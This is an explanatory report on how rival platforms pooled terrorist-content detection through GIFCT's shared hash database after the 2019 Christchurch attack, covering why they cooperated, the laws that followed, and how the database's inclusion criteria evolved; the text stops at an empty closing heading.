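# How rival technology platforms pooled counter-terrorism detection after the Christchurch attack, and what it shows for AI developers

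## The Christchurch attack and the cooperation that already existed

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a nonprofit organisation through which competing internet companies help one another find terrorist material on their services. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017. Its best-known tool is a shared database of digital fingerprints, called hashes, that lets one company recognise a video or image another has already identified. Members also alert one another when attackers publish material about an attack. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), 39 platforms belonged to the forum at the end of 2025, and the database held about 2.4 million hashes. A platform here is an online service where users post or store their own material, such as a social network, video site or file-sharing service.

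Many of these companies compete for the same users and advertising, yet they share this part of their safety work. The companies that build the most capable AI models are also rivals and face some common dangers, so the forum's history is relevant to whether they could do something similar. The attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 shaped much of that history.

### The attack and the spread of the video

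On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked the Al-Noor Mosque and the Linwood Islamic Centre while worshippers were praying, according to the terms of reference in the New Zealand Government's *Royal Commission of Inquiry into the Terrorist Attack on Christchurch Mosques* (2019). The Royal Commission counted 51 people killed and another 40 with gunshot injuries. The gunman pleaded guilty in March 2020 and was sentenced that August to life imprisonment without parole, the first such sentence in New Zealand.

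Shortly before setting out to kill, the attacker posted links on Facebook to copies of a manifesto on seven file-sharing sites. He then posted an anonymous message on 8chan, a discussion board that attracted white supremacists, directing readers to his Facebook page. The Royal Commission of Inquiry found that he meant this message to get an online community to spread the manifesto and the coming video, and that it succeeded. He broadcast the attack on Facebook Live.

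Within about a week, Facebook published two accounts of what followed. Its deputy general counsel wrote *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), and its head of product management wrote the longer *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019). Their figures agree. The broadcast drew fewer than 200 views while it was live and about 4,000 in total before Facebook took it down. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast started and 12 minutes after it ended, which means the broadcast lasted 17 minutes.

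New Zealand police prompted Facebook to remove the video, and Facebook says it acted within minutes of hearing from them. It is less clear when they made contact. On the day of the attack, the company said police had alerted it "shortly after the livestream commenced" (statement printed in Fortune, 2019). But according to *Broken Promises*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, the video came down only after the stream had ended. Neither of Facebook's later accounts gives a time for the call or the removal, and both mention that police had asked the company to withhold certain details.

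Facebook's automatic detection and user reporting systems both failed to catch the broadcast. The detection software had to be trained on many thousands of examples, and Rosen explained that footage of this kind was too rare to supply them. A more sensitive system would also have flagged large numbers of streamed video games, which can look similar, and made real emergencies harder to find. Facebook prioritized user reports about videos that were still live, but it prioritized reports about recently ended videos only when they concerned suicide. The first person to report the Christchurch video gave a different reason, so Facebook handled the report through slower procedures.

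Before Facebook learned of the video, an 8chan user had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site, and Rosen believed that the wider circulation began there. In the first 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these, roughly 80 per cent, as users tried to upload them, and removed the other 300,000 or so after they had appeared. Facebook did not publish how many people watched those 300,000 copies, so the original's 4,000 views do not measure how many people saw the attack. Facebook later reported 4.5 million removals, as the Tech Transparency Project noted, but that total covers all content related to the attack over a longer period.

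Facebook also found more than 800 visually distinct variants of the video. Rosen attributed some to a core group that kept editing the video to defeat detection, but many came from people with no such aim. They filmed a television or computer screen with a phone, recorded their own screens, or passed on a clip someone had sent them. Websites recut the footage to attract visitors, and television channels broadcast parts of it. When the picture had changed too much for a match, Facebook used experimental software that compared the soundtrack.

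After the attack, YouTube also removed tens of thousands of videos and closed hundreds of accounts, according to a company statement in The Hill's *YouTube removed ‘tens of thousands’ of videos after New Zealand shooting*. New copies arrived at times as fast as one per second. YouTube normally sent suspect videos to human reviewers, with good reason. In the first quarter of 2019, they examined more than a million suspected terrorist videos and found that fewer than one in ten broke its terrorism rules. Slater (2019), in *Written Testimony of Derek Slater*, told the US Congress on Google's behalf that after Christchurch the company suspended this step and rejected new clips automatically, without checking whether they were news. YouTube's total was much smaller than Facebook's, but the two may not be comparable because Facebook counted blocked attempts and Google did not explain whether it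 had done the same.

Twitter gave Congress no count of copies, but Pickles (2019) stated in *Written Testimony of Nick Pickles* that 70 per cent of views of the footage on Twitter came from posts by verified accounts, whose holders Twitter had confirmed to be who they claimed. These accounts included news outlets and people condemning the violence. Other users posted excerpts to rebut conspiracy theories, or because they regarded removal as censorship. Twitter removed the footage in all these cases.

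### Why a removed video comes back, and what a hash does about it

When a company deletes a video, it deletes only the copies on its own service. Anyone who has saved the video or filmed it from a screen can upload it elsewhere, and the next company has to find it on its own, often after people have begun to watch. Links add to the problem, because removing a post leaves the linked file online, where others can link to it again. Twitter did not host long videos or documents, so people promoting terrorism used it to post links to files on other services.

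Companies can share hashes of the videos they remove, which avoids circulating the material they want to suppress. A hash is a string of digits that a program computes from a file. The same program always produces the same string from the same file, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. For example, when a video site removes an attack video, it computes the hash and adds it to the shared database. A social network runs the same program on its users' uploads and compares the results with the database. If a hash matches, the network knows that another company has already identified the video, and it can block the upload or have its own staff look at it. The database holds no videos, and GIFCT states that the process involves no sharing of user data.

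Hash matching is weak against altered files. With the strictest kind of hash, any change to a file produces a different string. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone slightly alters an image or video, but larger changes can defeat these too. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, called them "fragile" in remarks that Good Morning America reported after the attack. He added that many of the people re-uploading the video had practiced beating such systems by posting copyrighted material. Each time they succeeded, a company had to notice the new version and make a new fingerprint, as happened with the 800 variants.

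### What the companies had built before 2019

Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft announced the shared database on 5 December 2016, more than two years before the Christchurch attack, as Kokalitcheva reported that day in *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content* (2016). Facebook was to host it, according to RFE/RL's *Social-Media Giants Team Up To Curb Terrorist Content* (2016).

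The joint announcement, which Google published as *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, required little of each company. They would begin by sharing hashes of the "most extreme and egregious" images and videos they had removed, the material most likely to break the rules of all four. Each company would decide which hashes to contribute. A match would not lead to automatic removal, because each company would still apply its own definition of terrorist content. Users would keep any right of appeal their platform already gave them.

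The database was operating by the spring of 2017. Google's *Update on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* recorded that by December the database held more than 40,000 hashes and seven more services had joined: Ask.fm, Cloudinary, Instagram, Justpaste.it, LinkedIn, Oath and Snap. Two of the seven belonged to companies that were already taking part, since Facebook owned Instagram and Microsoft owned LinkedIn.

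Between those two dates, on 26 June 2017, the four companies announced GIFCT in a joint statement published by Microsoft (2017). They said it would give structure to their existing work, including the database and their talks in the EU Internet Forum, which brings European governments and internet companies together. They also promised to fund research and to help smaller companies, which had fewer means of finding terrorist material. By the end of 2017, the forum's workshops had reached 68 smaller companies, above its target of 50. At this stage GIFCT was a joint project of its members, who took turns chairing it. Google chaired it for about a year and a half before Facebook took over in 2019.

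A second exchange dealt with links. From about mid-2018, when Twitter removed a post or account that had linked to terrorist material on another company's service, it alerted that company so the material could be dealt with there. Pickles described the method as simple rather than high-tech. By June 2019, the exchange covered 12 companies and more than 14,000 web addresses.

The size of the database at the time of the attack is uncertain. Pickles and Bickert both testified before the same committee of Congress on the same day, three months after the attack. Pickles said the database held more than 100,000 hashes, while Bickert (2019), speaking for Facebook in *Testimony of Monika Bickert*, said it held hashes for more than 200,000 distinct images or videos. These statements can both strictly be true, but the gap suggests that the members were not counting in the same way.

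The larger limitation was the database's scope. GIFCT explains that members could originally add only images and videos produced by entities on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list. That list includes ISIS and al-Qaeda, the groups the companies focused on most at the time. Facebook testified that it used software to score posts for signs of support for those two groups, and contracted outside researchers to find their propaganda before anyone uploaded it to Facebook.

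That approach suited an organisation that issued official propaganda. Investigators could collect a new release at its source and hash it in advance, and Rosen noted that such videos went mainly to committed followers and that mainstream broadcasters and ordinary users did not pass them on. Investigators could not hash one man's live broadcast before it happened. The Christchurch attacker also belonged to no group on the UN list. Some members' own rules already covered more than the shared criteria did. Facebook had banned more than 200 white supremacist organisations, and 93 of the 184 violent groups that Twitter had acted against combined violence against civilians with some form of white supremacism.

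The members used the database anyway. By 18 March, three days after the attack, they had shared hashes of more than 800 visually distinct videos, along with web addresses and notes on how each company was enforcing its rules, according to GIFCT's *Industry Cooperation* (2019). Wright (2019) reported in *Platform companies unveil details on extremist content* that by September the database contained over 1,000 hashes related to the attack. GIFCT gives only the year, 2019, for the first widening of its criteria, which added footage that attackers make of their own violence. The members either changed the rules within three days or shared the hashes first and changed the rules later.

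It is harder to establish how much this sharing achieved. Facebook made its own hash of the original video and used it to catch similar copies on Facebook and Instagram, so the 1.2 million blocked uploads do not measure what the common database contributed. In their written testimonies in June 2019, none of the three companies gave a figure for copies caught with another company's hash. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, concluded from the video's spread nearly two years after GIFCT's founding that "we all have reason to doubt the effectiveness of the GIFCT", according to the committee's record of the hearing, *Examining Social Media Companies' Efforts to Counter On-line Terror Content and Misinformation* (2020). The companies instead argued for more cooperation of the same kind.

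### What changed afterwards

- 15 May 2019: Facebook, Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. They also committed themselves to a nine-point plan, which Facebook (2019) published.
- 24 July 2019: GIFCT (2019) added crisis response to its core mission.
- 23 September 2019: GIFCT (2019) reported that it had by then introduced the Content Incident Protocol, a procedure for responding jointly to attacks like Christchurch. The founding companies announced in the same month that the forum would become an independent nonprofit with its own staff, as GIFCT's *About* page recounts.
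- After 2021: GIFCT extended the inclusion criteria again, to attackers' manifestos and to web addresses that lead to material the criteria cover.
- September 2025: GIFCT launched a revised set of response procedures. The Content Incident Protocol was among those it retired, according to GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework*.
- During 2025: seven companies joined, among them TikTok and the AI developer Anthropic. X, the former Twitter and one of the four founders, left to concentrate on its internal safety work, by GIFCT's account.

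## Getting rival companies to cooperate

Facebook carried the Christchurch attacker's live broadcast, yet by September 2019 its competitors had agreed to a joint plan, a shared crisis procedure and a permanent organisation to continue the work. YouTube and Twitter had also failed, having struggled with copies of the video, but Microsoft and Amazon took part even though they had drawn much less criticism.

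There are four plausible reasons the companies cooperated. They may have feared that one firm's failure would damage the reputation of all of them. They may have wanted to head off regulation, or to satisfy investors and advertisers. Or the reason may have been practical, since copies of a video move from service to service and no company can deal with them alone. The companies could have had several of these motives at once, but who joined, when they acted and what they agreed to do would likely depend on which motives were strongest.

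### The steps from May to September 2019

The Christchurch Call was a government initiative that Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, presented in Paris two months after the attack. Seventeen countries and eight technology companies agreed to the text, according to The Spinoff's *The Christchurch call* (2019). The eight included two French companies, the video site Dailymotion and the search engine Qwant, as well as both Google and YouTube, which Google owns.

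The text in the French foreign ministry's *Christchurch Call* sets out "collective, voluntary commitments". WHYY's *World leaders, tech execs pledge to curb online violence* reported that none is legally binding. The companies promised to hinder the spread of terrorist material, possibly by developing technology together or expanding the use of shared hashes. They also promised to reduce the risk of livestreamed violence and to study how their algorithms sometimes promote extremist content. The United States declined to join, and the White House cited "respect for freedom of expression", according to The Independent's *Trump administration refuses to join post-Christchurch shooting pledge*.

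On the same day Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter issued their own nine-point plan, printed in full in Microsoft's *The Christchurch Call and steps to tackle terrorist and violent extremist content* (2019). Five of the points were things each company would do by itself:

- prohibit terrorist and violent extremist content explicitly in its terms of use;
- give users a clear way to report such content;
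- keep investing in detection technology;
- put "appropriate checks" on livestreaming, such as vetting the people who broadcast;
- publish regular transparency reports on what it detected and removed.

The other four required joint work. The companies would build shared data sets and detection tools, including tools that small companies could use. They would create a crisis protocol with governments and non-governmental organisations to share information quickly during an attack. They would also educate the public and support research into the causes of online hate.

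The plan contained no deadlines, numerical targets or penalties, and it left out the Call's commitment on algorithms. Recommendation algorithms help sell advertising by holding users' attention, so rivals have commercial reasons to keep them private. The companies cooperated most on sharing hashes of terrorist videos. These hashes have little commercial value, so a company gives up almost nothing by handing them to a competitor.

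In September the forum's members met Ardern, Macron and other leaders at the United Nations and announced that GIFCT would become independent. GIFCT said the spread of the Christchurch video had "illustrated the need to do even more", and that an "industry-led framework" suited the task best. Companies would control the operating board, while governments and civil society would sit on an advisory committee. The United States had already agreed to join that committee, four months after refusing to sign the Call. The White House was evidently more willing to advise a company-run body than to endorse a pledge by governments. GIFCT later registered as a nonprofit in the United States.

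### How one company's failure can hurt its rivals

The business scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in 2002 that the companies in an industry can share a "reputation commons", a reputation that, like a pasture or fishery, many use and anyone can spoil. Barnett and King developed the idea in their 2008 paper *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* and tested it on the American chemical industry.

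A reputation commons arises when outsiders cannot judge each company separately, so one company's conduct changes what they believe about the others. Outsiders usually cannot see how well a chemical plant prepares for accidents or a platform detects violent videos, so they treat one visible failure as information about similar companies. They may also penalise a whole industry because that is simpler. When the US government could not establish which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up.

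In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. A Dow Chemical executive later recalled his company learning that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". At the end of 1989 the industry's trade association began introducing Responsible Care, a programme under which companies opened their plants to visitors, informed local communities about risks and helped one another in emergencies.

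Barnett and King studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They measured how far other companies' share prices moved from their expected values over the five days after each accident. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their share price. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care the loss was about 1.1 per cent, and afterwards it was negligible. They also tested whether investors had just forgotten Bhopal, and found no significant effect of elapsed time.

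Responsible Care reduced the damage that a member's accident did to the rest of the industry, but Barnett and King found no evidence that it protected members more than non-members. Earlier research had found that members did not cut their pollution faster than non-members. A joint programme can therefore calm the public without making its members' operations safer, for instance by supplying reassuring information after an accident.

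This is good evidence that companies in an industry share a reputation, but weaker evidence that sharing one makes them cooperate. Barnett and King took no position on whether these losses had led the chemical companies to act, and their models explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in share prices. Platforms also differ from chemical plants because users can see some failures themselves and know which service they happened on.

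### When joining pays

When an industry's reputation improves, every company in it benefits, even one that leaves the cost to its rivals. A small example with invented figures shows how this free riding can prevent cooperation and what can overcome it.

Suppose an industry has ten equal companies, and joining a common safety programme costs a company 6 units a year in staff, engineering and legal work. Each company that joins improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 1 unit to every company, including those that have not joined.

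If all ten companies join, each receives 10 units and gives up 6, for a gain of 4. If none join, none gain, so all ten would prefer a full programme to none. But a company that leaves while the other nine stay receives 9 units and gives up nothing. However many rivals have joined, a company gains 1 unit by joining and gives up 6. Every company therefore does better by staying out, and the programme never starts.

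Shared hashes change the calculation because only participants can use them. Suppose that each participating rival's hashes are worth 1 more unit to a company inside the programme and nothing to a company outside. If *k* rivals have joined, a company that stays out receives *k*. A company that joins receives *k* + 1 from reputation and *k* from hashes, and pays 6, which leaves 2*k* − 5. Joining is better when 2*k* − 5 is greater than *k*, which requires at least six rivals to have joined.

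| Rivals already in | Stay out | Join, reputation benefit only | Join, reputation and hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 4 | 13 |

With hashes included, the industry can settle with either no companies or all companies taking part. The first company to join would lose 5 units, while a company that left after everybody had joined would fall from 13 units to 9. To get from one state to the other, enough companies have to move together. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube did something like this in 2016. They were also much larger than most of the companies that followed, so a newcomer gained access to a lot of material at once.

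A threatened law can keep companies cooperating even without hashes. Suppose that legislators will impose rules costing every company 8 units unless at least seven companies join. If six are in, the seventh gains 1 unit by joining (7 − 6) and loses 2 by refusing (6 − 8), so it joins. The eighth stays out because it receives 7 units outside and only 2 inside. Seven companies then fund the programme, and the other three benefit without contributing. The threat works only if companies believe that their joint effort will prevent the law.

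### The explanations and the calendar

The best explanation for why companies began cooperating is that copies of terrorist material moved between their services. If this was their motive, we would expect them to start sharing before a scandal forced them to, and to concentrate on practical tools. The shared database and Twitter's alerts about links both predate Christchurch, and members exchanged hashes of the video within days of the attack, well before anyone signed a pledge. By September GIFCT had also released hashing algorithms so that more companies could contribute. The same motive would also explain why Amazon took part, since it owned the livestreaming service Twitch and so faced the risk that had just caught Facebook unprepared.

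This practical motive does not explain why GIFCT changed its structure. Hash matching works equally well whether member companies take turns running the forum or an executive director runs it. The companies could have expanded the database in 2019 without a ceremony in Paris or an advisory committee of governments.

Fear of regulation accounts for those features better. If it was the motive, one would expect companies to act when legislators were active and to offer things that legislators wanted. The dates fit closely:

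- September 2018: the European Commission proposed a regulation that would require services to remove terrorist content within one hour of an official order.
- 4 April 2019: Australia's parliament passed a law on abhorrent violent material, 20 days after the attack.
- 8 April 2019: the British government proposed a legal duty of care for online services, with a regulator to enforce it.
- 17 April 2019: the European Parliament voted on its version of the Commission's proposal.
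- 24 April 2019: Ardern announced the Paris meeting.
- 15 May 2019: the companies signed the Call and published their plan.

The nine-point plan also overlapped with the Commission's draft, which would have required companies to prohibit terrorist material in their terms of use and to publish annual transparency reports. The plan included commitments to both. This overlap is only moderate evidence that the draft influenced the plan, because campaigners had asked for similar things and the largest platforms already did some of them. There is similar evidence from 2017. About two weeks before the four founders announced GIFCT that June, the British and French leaders said they would consider making companies legally liable for failing to remove extremist content.

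However, the threat of a law was not enough by itself. The European proposal had been public for six months before Christchurch, and the members had not turned GIFCT into an independent body. The attack made new laws much more likely and gave governments a reason to summon the companies. Governments organised the Paris meeting, so its date reflects their timetable as much as any decision by the industry.

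If shared reputation was the motive, companies that had done little wrong should have been willing to help repair the damage. Microsoft's and Amazon's signatures are consistent with that. Bennie Thompson's reaction in Congress is too, since he treated the spread of the video as grounds for doubting GIFCT as a whole. But this motive is hard to separate from fear of regulation. In the theory of the reputation commons, an industry-wide rule is one way outsiders punish every company for one company's failure. The European proposal was such a rule, because it covered services that store users' material whether or not they had ever failed to remove a terrorist video. A similar joint effort where no government was threatening to legislate would be a clearer test, but the events of 2019 do not provide one.

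Pressure from investors and advertisers is the weakest of the four explanations for what happened in 2019. It explains more about 2017, when large advertisers withdrew from YouTube after their advertisements appeared beside extremist videos, a few months before GIFCT's launch. After Christchurch, New Zealand's sovereign wealth fund organised a group of investors to press Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company, Alphabet, for stronger controls on livestreamed violence. Each company could have responded by improving its own service, without an industry forum. The financial pressure also seems to have been slight, as Facebook's revenue, nearly all of it from advertising, rose 27 per cent in 2019. Microsoft and Amazon joined even though they earned most of their money from sources other than advertising.

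Cooperation was useful because copies of terrorist content moved between services, and the companies gave up little by sharing hashes, which had low commercial value. Government pressure after the attack is the most likely reason the companies turned an informal arrangement into public commitments and a permanent organisation.

### The laws that followed

If the companies hoped to prevent legislation, they were too late in Australia. The Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Act 2019 made it a crime for a service to fail to remove abhorrent violent material "expeditiously". A company can be fined A$10.5 million or 10 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is greater. The law covers recordings of terrorist acts, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape and violent kidnapping, but only if a perpetrator or accomplice made them. GIFCT's wider criteria of 2019 also focused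 on attackers' own footage. Both changes were responses to the same video, so the similarity does not prove that either influenced the other.

The European Union took longer, adopting its regulation in April 2021 and applying it from June 2022. An authority in any member state can order a service to remove terrorist content or block access to it throughout the EU, and the service normally has one hour from receiving the order to comply. A company that persistently misses the deadline risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Such a rule could not have stopped the Christchurch broadcast, which lasted 17 minutes, but it could have forced slower services to remove or block copies.

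The regulation also requires services that authorities find to be exposed to terrorist content to take measures against it. The services may choose which measures to take, and they do not have to use automated tools. The Commission's original draft would have let authorities impose specific measures, including automated detection. The European Parliament and civil liberties groups opposed this because they feared general monitoring of what people upload. Their opposition explains the change at least as well as any confidence in the companies' voluntary work.

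In 2018, the Commission explained that it thought voluntary work was not enough because some affected services had not taken part and progress across the industry had been too slow. This is an example of the free-riding problem. GIFCT's founders could improve their own detection and offer to help others, but they could not compel a small file-sharing site to do anything. Barnett and King note that competition law often prevents an industry body from punishing even its own members.

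Britain passed the Online Safety Act in 2023. The law treats terrorism content as "priority illegal content" and lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, issue codes of practice and take enforcement action, according to Ofcom's annual report on the Act's technology notices. The first codes on illegal content took effect in March 2025. A UK government explanatory memorandum says that a service that follows all the relevant measures in the codes counts as having met its legal duty. A service may instead use another method if it can show that the method works equally well. This gives companies a strong reason to do what Ofcom recommends.

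In 2026 Ofcom recommended two practices that GIFCT's members already used. In June, its *Crisis response protocol* (2026) recommended that services prepare a plan for emergencies in which a surge of illegal or harmful content seriously threatens public safety in the United Kingdom. It also recommended that certain services keep a dedicated channel for law enforcement to reach them during a crisis. On 16 November, in *Online Safety* (2026), Ofcom recommended that certain services use hash matching to detect terrorism content, as it had proposed in June 2025. The measure still has to go through a parliamentary process before Ofcom can enforce it.

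### Whether cooperation averted, delayed or shaped the law

Voluntary cooperation did not avert regulation in Australia, the European Union or Britain. Congress did not follow Australia's example in the years after the attack, but this is weak evidence that GIFCT averted regulation, because the US government objected on free-speech grounds even to a voluntary pledge.

It is harder to rule out that legislators would have moved faster if the companies had done nothing. Nearly four years passed between the Commission's proposal and the date the regulation took effect, and Britain took four and a half years to turn its April 2019 proposal into an Act. But both laws raised difficult disputes about free expression and monitoring, which are enough to account for much of that time, and the British one also covered many harms besides terrorism. Australia's parliament acted within three weeks of the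 attack, even though the shared database already existed.

The case that cooperation shaped the law is stronger. By the time Ofcom considered hash matching for terrorism content, companies had used it for almost a decade, so the regulator could recommend a working method. But Ofcom could have extended hash matching to terrorism without GIFCT's example, because it already recommended the technique for images of child sexual abuse, which companies had detected this way since before GIFCT existed. Ofcom's crisis measures also differ from GIFCT's procedures, which exist mainly so that companies can alert one another. Ofcom asks each service to prepare its own plan and to be reachable by the authorities, and its definition of a crisis extends beyond attackers' videos to events such as a wave of online incitement.

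Governments in turn gained influence over the voluntary work. In July 2020, fifteen human rights and digital rights organisations wrote to GIFCT's new executive director with concerns about government participation in its advisory committee, according to Human Rights Watch's *Tech Firms Counterterrorism Forum Threatens Rights* (2020). An official's advice to a private forum is much harder to find out about or challenge than a legal removal order, which people can contest in court.

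Legal duties can also strengthen voluntary cooperation by reducing the advantage of staying out. *Banks' Reputation Commons*, which examines self-regulation in banking, recommends research into combining industry rules with government regulation. The British codes could produce such a combination. In the ten-company example, suppose that 4 of the 6 units it costs to join go towards a matching system, and that the law now requires every company to have one. A company that stays out while *k* rivals join then receives *k* − 4 instead of *k*, and one that joins still receives 2*k* − 5. Joining is now the better choice once two rivals have joined, rather than six.

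Small services may see this differently, because they may be unable to afford a matching system. Baker (2026), of the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, wrote the day after Ofcom's November decision that the terrorism measure would apply to all file-sharing platforms, including many small ones. He expected many of them to comply, block British users, or ignore the fines and wait for Ofcom to ask a court to block them. The last two responses would leave copies of an attack video available in other countries, where anyone could upload them again to the larger platforms.

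## Deciding what goes into the shared database

The companies in GIFCT do not share a definition of terrorism, and neither do governments. Each member writes rules for its own kind of service, such as a social network, file store, marketplace or encrypted messaging app. The founders therefore agreed only on which material a company may add to the shared database, and left each company to apply its own rules to a match. This meant the common rules, called the inclusion criteria, could be narrower than a member's own. GIFCT's *FAQs* describe the present thresholds as based on "areas of broad consensus amongst members".

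The founders also started with narrow criteria to protect users. A company can use a hash to find a matching file on its own service and then identify the user who posted or stored it. GIFCT (2021) acknowledged the possible repercussions for that user in *Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy*, its report on a year-long review of the criteria.

### The United Nations list

At first, an image or video could go into the database only if it came from an entity on a UN Security Council sanctions list and a member had removed it from its own service as terrorist content. GIFCT's documents differ on which UN list applied. Its recent annual reports refer to the list under Resolution 1267, which covers al-Qaeda and ISIS, while its 2021 report and current criteria refer to the consolidated list, which combines all the Council's sanctions lists. The consolidated list includes the Taliban,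 for example, but the 1267 list does not.

Using the UN list meant the companies did not have to judge groups themselves, and anyone can look up who is on it. It also protected them from individual governments, because no state can add its opponents without the agreement of others. When GIFCT interviewed all its members in February 2021, they worried that undemocratic governments would press them to adopt national lists. Some countries had put activist networks, journalists or opposition parties on their lists.

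But a list of organisations is hard to apply to individual users. Members told GIFCT that they could rarely be sure someone belonged to a listed group unless the person's account made it obvious. People who act alone are usually not on any list. The UN list also reflected what governments had chosen to pursue, which was mostly Islamist terrorism. In July 2021, 93 per cent of the hashes in the database were associated with UN-listed entities.

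### Attackers' own footage

GIFCT made the first exception for the Christchurch attack. It says it created a separate "crisis bank" in the database on 15 March 2019, the day of the attack, to share hashes of the attacker's material. In April, the companies developed the Content Incident Protocol, which turned the exception into a general rule.

Under that rule, footage qualifies if a perpetrator or accomplice made it and GIFCT has activated the required level of its incident response. Nobody has to establish which group, if any, the attacker belonged to. A bystander's film of the same attack does not qualify, which gives witnesses some protection. The drawback is that GIFCT has to decide how to respond to each attack. It had activated its response 35 times by the end of 2025, and 13 of those activations allowed members to share hashes.

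The new rule still left out the Christchurch attacker's manifesto, because manifestos usually circulate as PDFs and the database accepted only images and videos. Several months later, a gunman killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, and cited that manifesto as direct inspiration. A teenager in Singapore, whose planned attack the authorities stopped, also cited it as direct inspiration. GIFCT used these cases to argue for including manifestos. The cases are good evidence that later attackers read the document, but they cannot show whether hash matching would have kept it from them, since people determined to find a manifesto can look on services outside GIFCT.

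### Manifestos, branded propaganda and links

For the 2021 review, GIFCT commissioned papers from outside researchers and asked its 17 members whether to add more organisations to its list or define the content and behaviour it wanted to cover. The second approach can cover new movements before any government designates them, but its scope is harder to define. For example, instructions for making explosives also appear in forums about hunting, military training and fireworks, where they are legal and normal. Members feared that a rule against such material would affect much more than terrorism.

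GIFCT settled on three limited additions: attackers' manifestos, publications that carry a terrorist group's branding, and web addresses of terrorist material that Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that looks for such material online, had reported to the companies hosting it. GIFCT stores the addresses as hashes too, so that the database doesn't hold any personal information they might contain.

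GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) sets out the resulting criteria. Material from UN-listed entities and footage from attackers still qualify. Other material has to pass four tests:

- its producer is not a government body, such as a national army;
- it carries a visible or written sign of affiliation, such as a logo, slogan or code;
- the group or movement behind it has hatred of people at the core of its ideology, based on a characteristic such as race, religion, nationality, sex or disability;
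- the content itself calls for violence to further that ideology.

An item must also belong to one of the three new categories. GIFCT worked with outside experts to choose the first manifestos and the first neo-Nazi and white supremacist publications.

These tests would keep out a fireworks manual and give reviewers specific things to look for. But requiring a sign of affiliation works better for organised groups than for the threats GIFCT now expects. GIFCT (2024) observed, when it adopted its strategic plan for 2025 to 2027, that terrorists increasingly operate without identifiable organisations, and that some people turn to violence with no formal ties to a group or ideology.

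The hatred test also creates an inconsistency, because the rule on attackers' footage has no test of ideology. GIFCT has therefore accepted footage from attacks on a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, and a high school in Perry, Iowa, but a manifesto by either attacker that expressed no hatred of a protected group would not have qualified.

The criteria depend on who produced the material and, in some cases, what it contains, but not on how it was made. GIFCT said in the same plan that the criteria already cover synthetic content from terrorist and violent extremist actors, which would include AI-generated propaganda.

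### What the database holds

Members attach labels to explain why they included a hash. Behavioural labels describe the type of content, and incident labels name the attack it came from. The table compares the figures in GIFCT's *2024 Annual and Transparency Report* with those GIFCT published for the following year.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | about 2.3 million | about 2.4 million |
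| Distinct items | about 408,000 | about 408,000 |
| – images | about 330,000 | about 329,000 |
| – videos | about 78,000 | about 79,000 |
| – texts related to PDFs | about 200 | about 200 |
| Hashes with a behavioural label | about 91% | about 92% |
| Hashes with an incident label | about 13% | about 13% |
| *Share of behavioural labels:* | | |
| – glorification of terrorist acts | 75.94% | 75.62% |
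| – graphic violence | 16.65% | 16.02% |
| – recruitment and instruction | 5.27% | 6.29% |
| – imminent credible threats | 2.14% | 2.07% |

The database holds about six hashes for every distinct item. During 2025 it grew by about 123,500 hashes, but the number of distinct items barely changed. Members must have either added mainly new hashes of items already in the database or removed about as many items as they added.

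Glorification means content that praises, condones or celebrates an attack after it has happened. About seven in ten hashes carry this label, so most of the database consists of propaganda and celebration rather than threats or instructions. Some hashes have both kinds of label, so the two percentages add up to more than 100.

Four attacks account for about 95 per cent of the roughly 303,000 hashes with incident labels. The largest group, with 119,764, comes from a video of one person's killing in Udaipur, India, in June 2022. Christchurch has 90,772, Buffalo, New York, has 46,280 and Halle, Germany, has 32,258, while Louisville has three. These numbers are a poor guide to the seriousness of an attack, because they probably depend more on how widely a video spread, how often people altered it and how thoroughly members hashed the variants.

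The manifestos and publications GIFCT added after 2021 are a tiny part of the database, about 200 texts. That count somewhat understates their importance, because members can also hash the images inside a PDF, and one manifesto may circulate in thousands of copies.

### The lean towards Islamist groups

Civil society groups have long criticised the database for concentrating on Islamist material and neglecting white supremacists. The human rights assessment that GIFCT commissioned in its first year as an independent body found this view was widespread. GIFCT refers to an "Islamist extremist-bias" in counter-terrorism generally and presents its wider criteria partly as a remedy.

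The published figures show some movement towards including far-right material. Hashes from the Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo attacks, all carried out by far-right attackers, make up about 7 per cent of the database. That is a minimum for far-right material, since it excludes neo-Nazi publications and anything else without an incident label.

In 2021, all four behavioural labels applied only to UN-listed entities, so adding them up gave the listed entities' share of hashes, 93 per cent. GIFCT no longer restricts the labels to listed entities, and its breakdowns for 2024 and 2025 do not give that share. Knowing the share would not settle whether the criteria are fair, because a group that publishes more propaganda will have more hashes even under neutral rules.

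The imbalance matters most when companies make mistakes. If most hashes come from Islamist groups' content, wrongful matches will tend to affect people who post about those groups for legitimate reasons, such as reporters and human rights workers in places where ISIS operated.

### Lost evidence and shared mistakes

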